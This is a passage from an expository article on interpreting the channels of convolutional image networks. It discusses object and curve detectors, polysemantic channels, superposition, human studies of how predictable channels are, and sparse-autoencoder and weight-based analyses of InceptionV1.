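Gale and colleagues also report that over 99% of the pictures above unit 1199's best threshold were not Monarchs, and that this share was at least 96% for every unit they tested. They call this a false-alarm rate, but it is the share of *firing* pictures that lack the feature, which depends heavily on the base rate. Only 1,241 of the pictures, or 0.17%, were Monarchs. Unit 1199 had the best informedness, 0.91, so it must have fired on at least 91% of Monarchs and at most 9% of other pictures. Nine per cent of the other pictures is about 65,000, far more than the number of Monarchs. (By this arithmetic, non-Monarchs could make up at most 98% of the pictures above the unit's threshold, so the reported "over 99%" seems slightly too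 high.) If half the pictures had been Monarchs, more than nine in ten of those above the threshold would have shown one.

The disagreement over "object detectors" is partly about what standard a unit should meet. Gale and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a reasonable detector should have some threshold at which it fires for most of its class and produces more hits than false alarms. For Monarchs in this collection, a unit with a 90% hit rate would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.16% to meet this standard. That is demanding for a single unit in the middle of a network, which later layers can combine with thousands of others, but it is fair when a person wants to use one map to say what is in the picture.

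The convolutional channels were less selective than the fully connected units. In the fifth layer, the highest precision was 0.77, and the channel with the highest CCMAS (0.75) had a precision of only 0.05. Gale and colleagues also looked at convolutional channels in newer networks that earlier research had labelled as bus detectors because their maps overlapped with labelled buses. One of these, in a copy of VGG-16 trained on scenes, gave a nonzero response to 99% of bus pictures and 49% of the others. Its average response was ten times higher for bus pictures, and 53 of the 100 pictures it responded to most strongly showed buses, although only 300 of the 100,000 pictures did. This channel's response is therefore useful evidence of a bus only when it is strong.

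### A part or texture instead of an object

A good objection to these figures is that Gale and colleagues scored each unit against ImageNet's class labels, and a unit may track something that has no label. Channel 151 is an obvious example. Faces appear in pictures of many classes, so a score based on classes could make the channel look unselective even if it found every face. Similarly, if unit 1199 responds to a pattern of orange and black, it makes no error when it fails to respond to a Monarch seen edge-on or responds to another orange and black insect.

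Gale and colleagues accept part of this. They write that some units respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with a class, and that unit 1199's feature is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons at length, and in their essay *Zoom In* they remark that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

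Another of Gale and colleagues' experiments is consistent with the reply. They generated 100 synthetic images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Volunteers answered "yes" 71% of the time for units in the output layer, where each unit stands for one class, and 22% of the time for the fifth convolutional layer. Only 4% of the channels in that layer got a "yes" from at least 80% of the volunteers. But the researchers had told volunteers to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect stripe detector would have counted as uninterpretable.

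For one channel in that layer, the methods gave very different results. Everyone saw dogs in its synthetic images, and the photograph that activated it most strongly was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average response was "monitor".

The problem with this reply is that if a channel's feature can be anything, we can explain away every miss and false alarm by redefining the feature. To test the claim that unit 1199 detects an orange and black pattern, somebody would have to label that pattern in a large set of pictures and count again. Until then, the claim that the unit responds to some part of a butterfly is a guess with no known hit rate.

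### Channels with several unrelated features

Sometimes no single part or texture accounts for a channel's responses. Olah and colleagues call such channels polysemantic and describe one in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images made to excite this channel contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things, which suggests that the channel is not responding to a shared property, such as being shiny and rounded.

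A channel that responds to varied pictures isn't necessarily polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* points out that a single feature can cover very different views, such as a close-up of a dog's face and a dog in profile. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, criticize earlier methods for assuming that each neuron detects only one type of feature. Human, cat and lion faces plausibly belong together, so channel 151 may well detect one feature with several appearances. Dog faces and flowers are harder to group, so channel 2 might be polysemantic, or it might respond to some arrangement of shapes that both share. The webcam pictures don't show which.

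A polysemantic channel's false-alarm rate depends on the picture collection, so a rate measured on one collection may not hold for another. If we treat the InceptionV1 channel as a cat-face channel, it looks reliable on pet photographs, where cars are rare, but in street scenes most of its bright spots may be cars.

Olah and colleagues propose that training produces such channels because the network stores more features than it has channels, spreading each feature over several channels that also serve other purposes. They call this superposition. Their evidence is a car detector in one of InceptionV1's middle layers, which responds to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car channel, and the weights spread the car feature over several channels that seem to be mainly dog detectors.

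For example, four channels, A to D, can represent six features without losing information if each feature sets a different pair of channels to 1. Cars might use A and B, dogs A and C, and so on. Each channel then responds to three unrelated features, but a unit in the next layer can still pick out cars by adding A and B and subtracting C and D. A car gives 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. A dog gives 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0, and the other four features give 0 or −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The scheme fails if a car appears together with the feature that uses C and D, because all four channels are then 1 and the total is 0. It works well only if the features rarely occur together, which is also the condition that Olah and colleagues give for cars and dogs.

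If this is right, a bright map from channel A can mean three things, and you need the other maps to tell which. It is then natural to look for features in combinations of channels, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to split a layer's activations into many parts that are rarely active). Superposition is still a proposed cause, though. Olah and colleagues present it as their belief about what they saw in one network's weights, and the example above shows only that the arithmetic is possible.

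### Can people predict what excites a channel?

Most readers of activation maps infer what a channel responds to from example pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people can predict a channel's responses from such pictures. Each participant saw nine pictures that excite an InceptionV1 channel strongly and nine that excite it least. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, excites the channel.

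Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images. With a single photograph as the only example, they chose correctly 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no examples did little better. Experts on these networks did no better than laypeople. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between channels picked for their clarity and channels picked at random, which makes it less of a concern that published examples are unrepresentative.

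These scores are impressive, but the task is easy. One of the two photographs always activates the channel strongly, so guessing is right half the time, and the other photograph comes from the opposite end of the scale. Participants can also match pictures without knowing what the channel responds to. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that people chose correctly and could not tell how they had done it.

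Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made matching harder with a version of Zeiler and Fergus's grey square. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a channel and covered part of each with a 90×90-pixel square. They placed one square where it reduced the channel's response most and the other where it left the response highest. Participants had to choose the copy that produced the higher response. Because both copies show the same scene, participants couldn't rely on recognizing the kind of picture and had to know which part of it excites the channel.

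Accuracy was 60% with no examples and 67% with synthetic images. Photographs, mixtures of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch gave 66% to 67%. The two lead authors, who took the test as experts, scored in the same range. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess with a 50% chance of being right, 67% accuracy means they know it about a third of the time, and 60% means a fifth. The examples therefore added only a little to what people could tell from the covered photographs alone. This casts some doubt on synthetic images in particular, since they are supposed to isolate the feature that causes the response.

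Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the earlier two-photograph task on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They explain that photographs fall short here because features seldom appear alone. The strongest pictures for a feather channel would mostly show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the channel responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky.

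The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. Two of the designs were vision transformers, which are not convolutional. For each network, the team tested 84 randomly chosen units, with 30 participants per unit. One reason to expect progress was that a larger network has more units, so it has less need for superposition, in which features share units.

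With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every network, and none was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were, if anything, harder to predict. Networks that classified pictures more accurately, or made decisions more like a person's, were no easier to predict. This counts against the simple hope that the extra room in a larger network would separate features into different channels, but it doesn't refute superposition, since a larger network may also learn more features.

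Zimmermann and colleagues then ran a test that matters more for reading maps. For two of the networks, they kept the same examples but drew the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, and later from the 95th and 85th. Accuracy dropped sharply at the first step, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes did not reliably stay easy to predict. A response at the 99th percentile is still strong, but in a collection of 1.3 million photographs, about 13,000 excite the unit more, and the examples come from the very top of those.

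Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, with no separate group of very strong responses. This makes it less likely that a channel's behaviour changes suddenly between strong and weaker responses, which the examples could not have shown. Other features could still mix in gradually as the responses weaken, which would look like the flowers in channel 2 and the bus channel's responses to other pictures.

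They also found that neither a sharp, well-localized peak in a unit's map nor rare activation reliably predicted whether people understood the unit. A reader might take the first as a sign that the unit detects something definite, and the second as a sign that it is specialized.

All three studies summarize a channel's map by its average, so they test whether people can predict how strongly a whole picture activates a channel, but not whether they can predict where the map will be bright. A channel that responds perfectly to small faces would light up only one or two of the map's 169 cells and barely change the average.

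Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, so they published their data to help others build automatic substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes one, in which a model replaces the human participant and chooses between the two photographs. Since the model costs little to run, it can also score combinations of channels, for which no human results existed. The examples are still the pictures that activate each combination most strongly, so a good score is not evidence about moderate responses.

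## A curve detector in InceptionV1: one channel's responses across their whole range

Zimmermann and colleagues found that people who had seen only a channel's strongest examples were much worse at predicting its more moderate responses. One remedy is to study the moderate, weak and negative responses as well. In 2020, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this for ten channels in InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves. The work took months instead of the week they had expected. Much of their article on curve detectors is about one channel, 3b:379, which is number 379 in a layer they call 3b.

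Curves are a good test case because a computer can draw any number of them and the channels that detect them sit only a few layers above the pixels. ImageNet has no class for curves, just as it has none for faces.

### Four claims about one channel

Cammarata and colleagues suspect that people who argue over whether a channel "detects" something are often arguing about different claims. It is fairly easy to show that whenever the channel responds strongly, the picture contains a curve. They make four claims that are harder to establish.

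| Claim | What it means | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The channel responds to curves, rather than to something that tends to accompany them | Feature visualization; contributions from the previous layer |
| Generality | It responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Curves drawn by computer |
| Purity | It has no meaningful second function | Photographs sampled at every level of response; contributions |
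| Family | Together, the curve channels cover all orientations | Rotated photographs and drawn curves |

Feature visualization also gives some quick support for purity. Every synthetic image that Cammarata and colleagues made to excite a curve channel contained curves, even when they set the procedure to produce varied images. This makes it unlikely that the channel responds about equally to two kinds of picture. It could still respond weakly to a second kind, which a search for the strongest response would not find.

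### From matching curves to opposing ones

Cammarata and colleagues looked for such a second kind by sampling ImageNet pictures at every level of response, including the negative values that ReLU removes. Each picture is a crop the size of the receptive field, so it gives a single number. The average pre-activation of 3b:379 is about −200, and only 11% of the values are above zero. Among these positive values, frequency falls exponentially with strength.

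| Pre-activation | What the pictures mostly show | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Clear curves in the channel's preferred orientation | High |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, which are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise flawed | Low |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs at all, and some curves about 45° off | Zero or close to it |
| Strongly negative | Curves turned more than 45° from the preferred orientation | Zero |

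The response weakens as the picture departs from the ideal curve, and no unrelated kind of picture dominates the weaker responses. Other channels behave differently. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a channel in ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, whose highest activations come from snow and skiing. At lower activations it responds mostly to dog-like animals, which a reader looking only at the strongest examples would miss.

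After ReLU, a straight line and an opposing curve can look the same, like the all-black picture and the reversed edge in the worked example. A dark cell in this channel's map may therefore be where there is a very clear curve that faces the wrong way.

### Labelling photographs without seeing the activations

Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing their activations, because knowing that a picture excites a curve channel would incline him to find a curve in it. He drew a fixed number from each band of 100 activation points, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. He labelled a picture "curve" if it had a curve across most of its width in an orientation close to the one in the feature visualization, "imperfect curve" if it had a similar curve with at least one significant defect, "opposing curve" if its curve was more than 45° away from that orientation,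 and "unrelated" if it had no curve.

The labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the highest activations and opposing curves at the lowest. But the channel also responded to many pictures that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. When he and his colleagues traced what drove those responses, they found subtle curves in many of them. He had trouble spotting faint curves partly because, after hundreds of pictures, he was seeing afterimages and could not always tell a real curve from an illusion. The article suggests that in these cases the channel is better at detecting curves than people are. That may be true, but the evidence comes from rechecking pictures where the labels disagreed with the channel. A fair test would have a second person, using the same aids, also look for faint curves in pictures that did not activate the channel.

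Equal samples from every band hide the fact that strong responses are extremely rare. After correcting for this, Cammarata and colleagues found a bigger difficulty, which is that the channel responded weakly or not at all to most of the pictures classified as curves. On the face of it, this makes it a poor curve detector.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves, and some arithmetic shows how that could happen. Out of 10,000 cases, the channel fires in 1,100. If the strengths follow an exponential distribution, about 5% of these, or 55, are more than three times as strong as the average response. If the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of the 8,900 cases where the channel is silent, that makes 89 false curves, more than the 55 strong responses. For this reason they did not publish the usual graph of precision against hit rate.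 The caution is sensible, but it leaves the channel's hit rate on photographs unknown, and a reader would need that number to trust that a dark cell means no curve.

### Weighting each response by its strength

Cammarata and colleagues question whether counting cases is the right way to judge a channel at all, since in most cases it does nothing. They propose measuring how much each kind of picture contributes to the channel's average activation, or expected value. If nine unrelated pictures give responses of 10 each and one curve gives 110, the curve is only a tenth of the cases but supplies 110 of the total of 200, or 55%. In general, the share for pictures with label L is

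$$\text{share}(L)=\frac{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,P(L\mid a)\,da}{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da}$$

where a is the activation, p(a) is how common that activation is, and P(L | a) is the share of pictures at that activation with the label L. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together also happen to make up 55%. Cammarata and colleagues consider this a conservative figure. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy pictures that make the channel misfire.

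Weighting responses this way makes sense because the channel's average contribution to a unit in the next layer is its expected value times the connecting weight. Activations of zero add nothing to that contribution. By this measure, more than half of what 3b:379 passes on comes from curves of some kind.

But that also means the measure doesn't count missed curves. If the channel didn't respond to nine curves out of ten, those nine would add zero to both the numerator and denominator, and the share for curves would stay high as long as unrelated pictures didn't activate the channel either. The 55% measures what makes up the channel's output, not how many curves the channel detects, so the original worry about missed curves remains.

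The weighting also gives the very strongest responses less importance than one might expect. For an exponential distribution, we can calculate the share of the total from responses above any given strength.

| Responses stronger than | Share of all responses above zero | Share of the total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 61% | 91% |
| The average | 37% | 74% |
| Twice the average | 14% | 41% |
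| Three times the average | 5% | 20% |
| Five times the average | 0.7% | 4% |

About four fifths of the total comes from responses below three times the average. The 55% therefore depends heavily on pictures that produce middling responses, where curves are faint or flawed and the labels are least certain. If most of the "unrelated" pictures contain faint curves, the true share is higher, but Cammarata and colleagues don't report how many do.

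Expected value is also only a stand-in for the effect on the network's answers. For example, Cammarata and colleagues mention max pooling, where only the highest value in a block matters. Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect more directly by setting each channel of ResNet-50 to zero and recording the change in accuracy and loss (a measure of error) on ImageNet's validation pictures. On average over all channels, the 10% of pictures with the strongest responses accounted for 31% of a channel's total effect, but in an early group of layers they accounted for only 17%. Strong responses matter out of proportion to their number, which agrees with the idea behind the weighting. But in that early group, the weaker half of the pictures still accounted for 38% of the effect, so we can't dismiss weak responses. Oikarinen and Weng ranked whole pictures by the average of a channel's map, and no one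 has published the same measurement for 3b:379.

### Clocks, and what drove the response

Many of the pictures that most strongly excite 3b:379 show clocks. The channel might therefore detect clocks, or their hands or numerals, rather than the curves that appear with them.

The contributions from the previous layer, 3a, can settle this, because together with the bias they add up exactly to the channel's pre-activation. If the channel responded to a clock because of its numerals, the large contributions would come from 3a channels and positions that respond to numerals. To make these contributions readable, Cammarata and colleagues synthesized an image that excites the 3a channels in proportion to their contributions. They conclude from the prominent curves in this image that the channel responds to the curve of the clock rather than to the clock.

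The image uses the absolute size of each contribution, so it shows everything that influenced the response but not which contributions excited the channel and which inhibited it. The method also goes back only one layer and relies on feature visualization to identify what the 3a channels respond to. Still, it gives much better evidence than the list of strongest pictures, because it accounts for the whole of a particular response.

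Clocks may not be entirely incidental, though. The feature visualizations for curve channels contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which Cammarata and colleagues call combing. They don't know what causes it, but one of their guesses is that many curves in the modern world have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the minute marks on a clock. If the marks add to the response, a clock's rim should excite the channel more than a bare arc would, and "curve" slightly simplifies what the channel detects.

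### Drawn curves, angles and small changes

Photographs come without measurements of the curves in them, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves, varying the orientation and radius, and recorded the channel's response to each drawing. Because they knew exactly what was in every picture, labelling errors could not affect the result.

Some of these drawings, each a few strokes on a plain background, produced responses in 3b:379 that were 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The channel's responses have a much longer tail than a bell-shaped distribution, in which such a value would essentially never occur. If the exponential pattern holds that far out, and silent cases count as zero, about one case in 570,000 would give a response as strong. The drawings that produced the strongest responses had about the same orientation and curvature as the feature visualization.

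The responses form a triangle when plotted against orientation and curvature. Tightly curved arcs excite the channel over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones because a tight arc contains more orientations, and a circle contains all of them. A straight edge, which is a curve with an infinite radius, gets a partial response in a narrow band of orientations. Changing the colour of the curve or filling in the shape made little difference. These results support the claim of generality, but they also mean that a moderate activation could come from a gentle curve in the right orientation or from a tight one rotated somewhat away from it.

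Cammarata and colleagues tested whether the channel responds to any shape with the right orientation by showing it angles, each made of two straight lines that meet at a corner. The channel responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both lines roughly followed that curve. When they rounded the corner in steps, the strongest response rose with each step, so the channel prefers curves to angles. The weaker response to angles follows from how much an angle resembles a curve, and they count this as compatible with purity. It is another reason not to assume that a weak bright spot on an activation map is a curve.

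The edges of the triangle are ragged. In places, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the channels fragile and expect to find worse cases among the many possible changes to individual pixels. They saw the same fragility in other groups of channels, beginning in the network's second layer. The channel responds to curves on average over many pictures, but two nearly identical curves can produce quite different values.

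### Tuning curves for the whole family

In neuroscience, a "tuning curve" is a graph of a cell's response against one property of the stimulus. Cammarata and colleagues rotated pictures and plotted the responses of all the curve channels in 3b together. Each channel's response formed a bump around its preferred orientation, and as one channel's response faded, its neighbour's rose. If the ten channels' preferred orientations were evenly spaced over 360°, they would be 36° apart.

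The curve detectors are not evenly spaced in orientation. The plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, which weakens the claim that the family covers every orientation. Double-curve detectors, other channels in the layer that each respond to curves in two different orientations, partly explain the gaps because they help fill them.

Some curve channels in earlier layers also respond weakly to curves turned by 180°. Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes, and they are gone in 3b. Channel 406 in the next layer, 4a, shows why one kind of test isn't enough. Tested only on drawn curves, it looks like an impure detector for upward-facing curves, with odd side responses at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the odd responses belong to a tilted circle.

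The same approach has worked on another family of channels, which respond where a finely patterned area meets a coarsely patterned one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* tests them with drawings that vary the orientation of the boundary and the ratio of the two patterns' frequencies. Each channel prefers a limited range of orientations, and together the channels cover the full circle.

In these studies, people had to guess which property to vary. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried to find such properties automatically. They recorded activations from a million photographs, used standard statistical methods to find the main directions in which the activations varied, and synthesized images along each direction. One method, independent component analysis, recovered the angle, frequency and phase of edges and several colour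 contrasts in InceptionV1's first two layers. But they had listed these properties beforehand and judged the images by eye, and they warn that this invites confirmation bias. They left the higher layers, including those with the curve channels, for future work.

### Comparison with recordings from single brain cells

Researchers have long studied the visual brain by showing simple shapes and recording from one cell at a time. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) used the stimuli from one such experiment. In that experiment, monkeys saw 51 simple shapes, each in up to eight rotations, while researchers recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the brain's visual pathway. Pospisil and colleagues showed the resulting 362 images to AlexNet and analysed 22,096 of its units.

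Many V4 cells prefer a certain curvature at a certain angle from the centre of a shape, such as a sharp point at the upper left. A simple model describes this preference as one bell-shaped curve for curvature multiplied by another for angle. Pospisil and colleagues fitted this model to every unit. Except in the first layer, where the shapes were too big for the receptive fields, the model fitted the units about as well as it fitted 109 V4 cells, although it fitted the V4 cells somewhat better after a correction for noise in the recordings. In an untrained network, only 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the model, and none matched the highest correlations in the trained network. Shuffling each unit's responses among the shapes also eliminated the good fits.

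An artificial unit is far easier to study than a brain cell. It gives the same output every time it processes the same image, whereas a brain cell's response varies from one trial to the next, so researchers have to show each shape repeatedly and average the responses. Cammarata and colleagues could also read every weight into 3b:379, which a recording from a single brain cell doesn't provide. They used these weights to divide the unit's response to a clock into exact contributions.

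In their V4 study, Pospisil and colleagues also moved the shapes around inside the receptive field, a test that would be useful for curve channels. For one unit in AlexNet's second layer that fitted the curvature model well, shapes shown 13 pixels to the left of centre still produced 87% of the maximum overall response, but their ranking by response had almost no relation to the ranking at the centre. This was typical of the second layer, and only the deepest four of AlexNet's eight layers were about as stable as V4. A tuning curve measured with centred drawings may therefore not hold for a curve a little to one side. In a map, a curve also excites neighbouring cells, for which it is off-centre, so the brightest cell is a better guide to orientation than the cells around it.

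Good fits to simple shapes could also mislead. Pospisil and colleagues looked up the photographs that most excited their best-fitting units. Units in the second layer responded to textures and lines inside objects as readily as to outlines, and one unit in the fifth layer preferred wolf ears and steeples. In layers 2 to 4, the best photograph excited the best-fitting units about twice as much as the best shape did, and in the output layer more than eight times as much. The shapes captured part of what excites these units, and less of it in deeper layers. Curve channels may have done well on drawings because Cammarata and colleagues made the drawings to suit them, and because a curve is simple enough to draw in full.

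As a further check on the reading, *Curve Circuits* (2021) replaced the learned channels with hand-made ones, whose responses to drawn curves were similar.

### Curves that have no channel of their own

If a photograph contains a curve in one of the orientations missing from the family, all ten maps may be dark, but the network may still have detected the curve. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing orientations in combinations of channels.

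Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's activations at single positions. Such a network rewrites the list of activations, x, as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each d_i is a fixed pattern across channels, called a feature of the autoencoder, f_i(x) is the strength of that pattern at this position, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total strength of the patterns, so that only a few are active at a time. InceptionV1 divides layer 3b into parallel branches with kernels of different sizes. Gorton used the branch with 5×5 kernels, which contains most of the curve channels, and looked for eight times as many features as there were channels.

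Gorton then measured how the features responded to the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known curve channels, and others responded to curves in orientations where those channels had left a gap. The layer therefore carries information about these curves, spread over channels that nobody would have identified as curve detectors, so dark maps in all ten curve channels are poor evidence that a curve is absent.

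Gorton also decomposed the double-curve channel mixed3b/n/359 ("mixed3b" is the full name of layer 3b). The three features with the largest weights on it were a left curve, a right curve and another double curve. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had not fully separated the double curve into single curves, and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on active features. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew.

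This fits the idea that the channel stores two separate features in superposition. But it also shows that the answer depends on the penalty the researcher chooses, and nothing in the network determines which penalty is right. Gorton calls the work a very early report and doesn't claim to have tested how general the examples are. They do cover the range of activation, because for each feature Gorton sampled pictures from ten evenly spaced intervals between zero and the maximum. Gorton didn't test whether later layers use the new curve features, which would require removing them and seeing what changes.

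A later version corrects Gorton's assumption that each feature would stay within one branch. In autoencoders trained on the whole layer, many features were spread over several branches, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the correction affects them less than most.

### Later attempts to separate features

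*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated part of the work of rotating pictures. A group crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations at one point in a photograph and learns to predict the activations at the corresponding point in 32 versions of that photograph (16 rotations and their mirror images). In layer 3b, this separates lines from curves without anyone having to draw test lines or curves. A line feature's pattern repeats after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down, while a curve feature's repeats only after a full turn. The features also formed groups that largely matched the families researchers had earlier sorted by hand, and these groups were more distinct on a two-dimensional plot than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

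In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied the later layers 4a to 4e. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can have many features that almost never activate, so Bozoukov used a version that keeps the 32 strongest features at each position and sets the rest to zero. In several of these layers, many features concentrated in the 5×5 branch were about animals, such as animals facing left or right. As in Gorton's report, these are examples rather than a full count.

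A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, so a network that runs on its reconstruction behaves slightly differently from the original. The method in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead keeps the network and splits a channel that responds to several unrelated features into several channels that each respond to one. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) write in *DUNE* that this method needs labelled examples, unlike theirs.

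DUNE starts from the same contributions Cammarata and colleagues used for the clocks. It collects the positions where a channel responds most strongly, lists the previous layer's contributions at each, and groups positions with similar lists. If dogs and violins both excite a channel, they should do so through different inputs, so their positions should fall into different groups. DUNE then gives each group its own sub-channel and divides the incoming weights among the sub-channels.

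Suppose a double-curve channel has no bias and takes input from a left-curve channel with weight 3, a right-curve channel with weight 2 and a general contrast channel with weight 1. DUNE could split it into two sub-channels, one taking the left-curve input and the other the right-curve input, with half the contrast weight going to each. If the three inputs are 4, 0 and 2, the original pre-activation is 3·4 + 2·0 + 1·2 = 14. The sub-channels give 13 and 1, which add up to the same 14, so the rest of the network receives the same input as before. The two separate maps show a reader that the response came mostly from the left curve.

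However, the groups come only from the channel's strongest responses. Bağcı and colleagues note that including more of them may reveal a wider variety of features. With too few, the method could miss a function that appears only at lower activations, such as the response to dogs in the ResNet-50 channel for snow and skiing.

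## The same curve detectors read from their weights

*Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues, mostly uses images to work out what channel 3b:379 responds to. A researcher can also study the weights that lead into the channel, without running any image. Any second function the channel has must depend on these weights, even if nobody has tested the images that would reveal it.

### Kernels whose inputs are not colours

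In the first layer, a colour picture of a kernel shows the pattern it matches. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) includes such pictures for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Some kernels look like edges, ridges, corners or blobs, so we can guess what activates their channels without running an experiment. One is a 45° edge, deep orange in the top half and light blue in the bottom half, and another is the same edge in light orange and deep blue.

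The slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describe first-layer weights as "contextualized automatically", because they multiply red, green and blue values, and everybody knows what those are. In later layers, each weight multiplies the activation of another channel. If the weights from channel 57 to channel 212 are positive along a diagonal, 212 responds more when 57 is active along that diagonal. To tell what 212 detects from this, a reader also has to know what channel 57 responds to.

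In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues name this lack of context as one of three barriers that may have kept researchers from looking at hidden weights. The other two are that channels often influence each other through intermediate layers and that there are far too many weights to look at.

The weights between one input channel and one output channel form a small grid. To give them context, a feature visualization (a synthetic image) of each channel is printed beside the grid. These images work like variable names in a program. Olah points out that a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409". A picture can also convey more than a word. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentions that GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy the ear is and how much of its surroundings they take in, so the words "floppy ear" wouldn't distinguish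 them.

Labelling works badly for polysemantic channels. Olah and colleagues note that if a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single grid of weights between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

### Expanded weights and factors

InceptionV1's curve channels have an extra layer in the way. Before the 5×5 kernels of layer 3b, a 1×1 convolution squeezes the incoming channels into a much smaller number, called a bottleneck. Its channels are often polysemantic, so Voss and colleagues skip over them by multiplying the two sets of weights together. The result is an expanded weight. From early channel c to later channel k, at row u and column v of the kernel, it is

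$$E_{k,c}(u,v)=\sum_m w_{k,m}(u,v)\;w_{m,c}$$

where m runs over the bottleneck channels. Suppose there are two of these. The early channel feeds them with weights 2 and −1, and they feed the later channel with weights 3 and 4. The expanded weight is 3·2 + 4·(−1) = 2. This ignores the ReLU between the two layers, which sometimes matters a great deal.

Multiplying weights across more layers can reveal a simpler pattern. Channel 3b:208 responds to a black-and-white centre, and its strongest inputs are channels that compare black and white with colour. The expanded weights one layer further back show that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

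The number of weights is harder to deal with. In the small cat-and-dog network from the beginning, the fourth layer has 256 channels and the fifth has 512, so 131,072 grids of 3×3 weights connect them. Voss and colleagues usually look only at the largest weights, and they say they don't know how much the many small ones contribute.

They also use non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a big table of numbers as sums of a few patterns. The weights of the high-low frequency detectors, which respond where a finely patterned area meets a coarse one, are largely different arrangements of two patterns, one made of fine-texture channels and one of coarse-texture channels. With three patterns, each can be shown in its own colour, so a hidden kernel fits in one small picture, as a first-layer kernel does. These pictures showed that in networks that average each map at the end, the weights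 in the last few layers form horizontal bands.

Factorization has drawbacks, though. A pattern can mix unrelated channels. It also doesn't correspond to a unit with its own ReLU, which makes the later arithmetic messier.

### Reading off how a curve is detected

The curve channels in 3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues found that these channels take most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors earlier in the network. If an early curve channel and a 3b curve channel prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights in the 5×5 grid of expanded weights between them lie along an arc in the shape of the curve, and the rest are small negative numbers or zeros. At each point on the arc, a short piece of curve running in the right direction excites the 3b channel. If the two channels prefer opposing orientations, the weights along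 the arc are negative.

Suppose, for example, that the arc covers five positions and the bias is zero. At each position, the weight from the matching early channel is 2 and the weight from the opposing one is −2.

| Picture | Matching early channel | Opposing early channel | Pre-activation in 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full curve in the preferred orientation | 3 at five positions | 0 | 30 |
| A curve that follows the arc only briefly | 3 at two positions | 0 | 12 |
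| A straight line | 1 at three positions | 1 at three positions | 0 |
| An opposing curve | 0 | 3 at three positions | −18 |

The photographs gave the same order for 3b:379. The weights also explain the negative end, since they show that opposing curves inhibit the channel. But the table depends on an assumption about how the early channels respond to each picture. Those responses can't be read from the weights into 3b, although one could in principle trace them back through earlier layers to the pixels.

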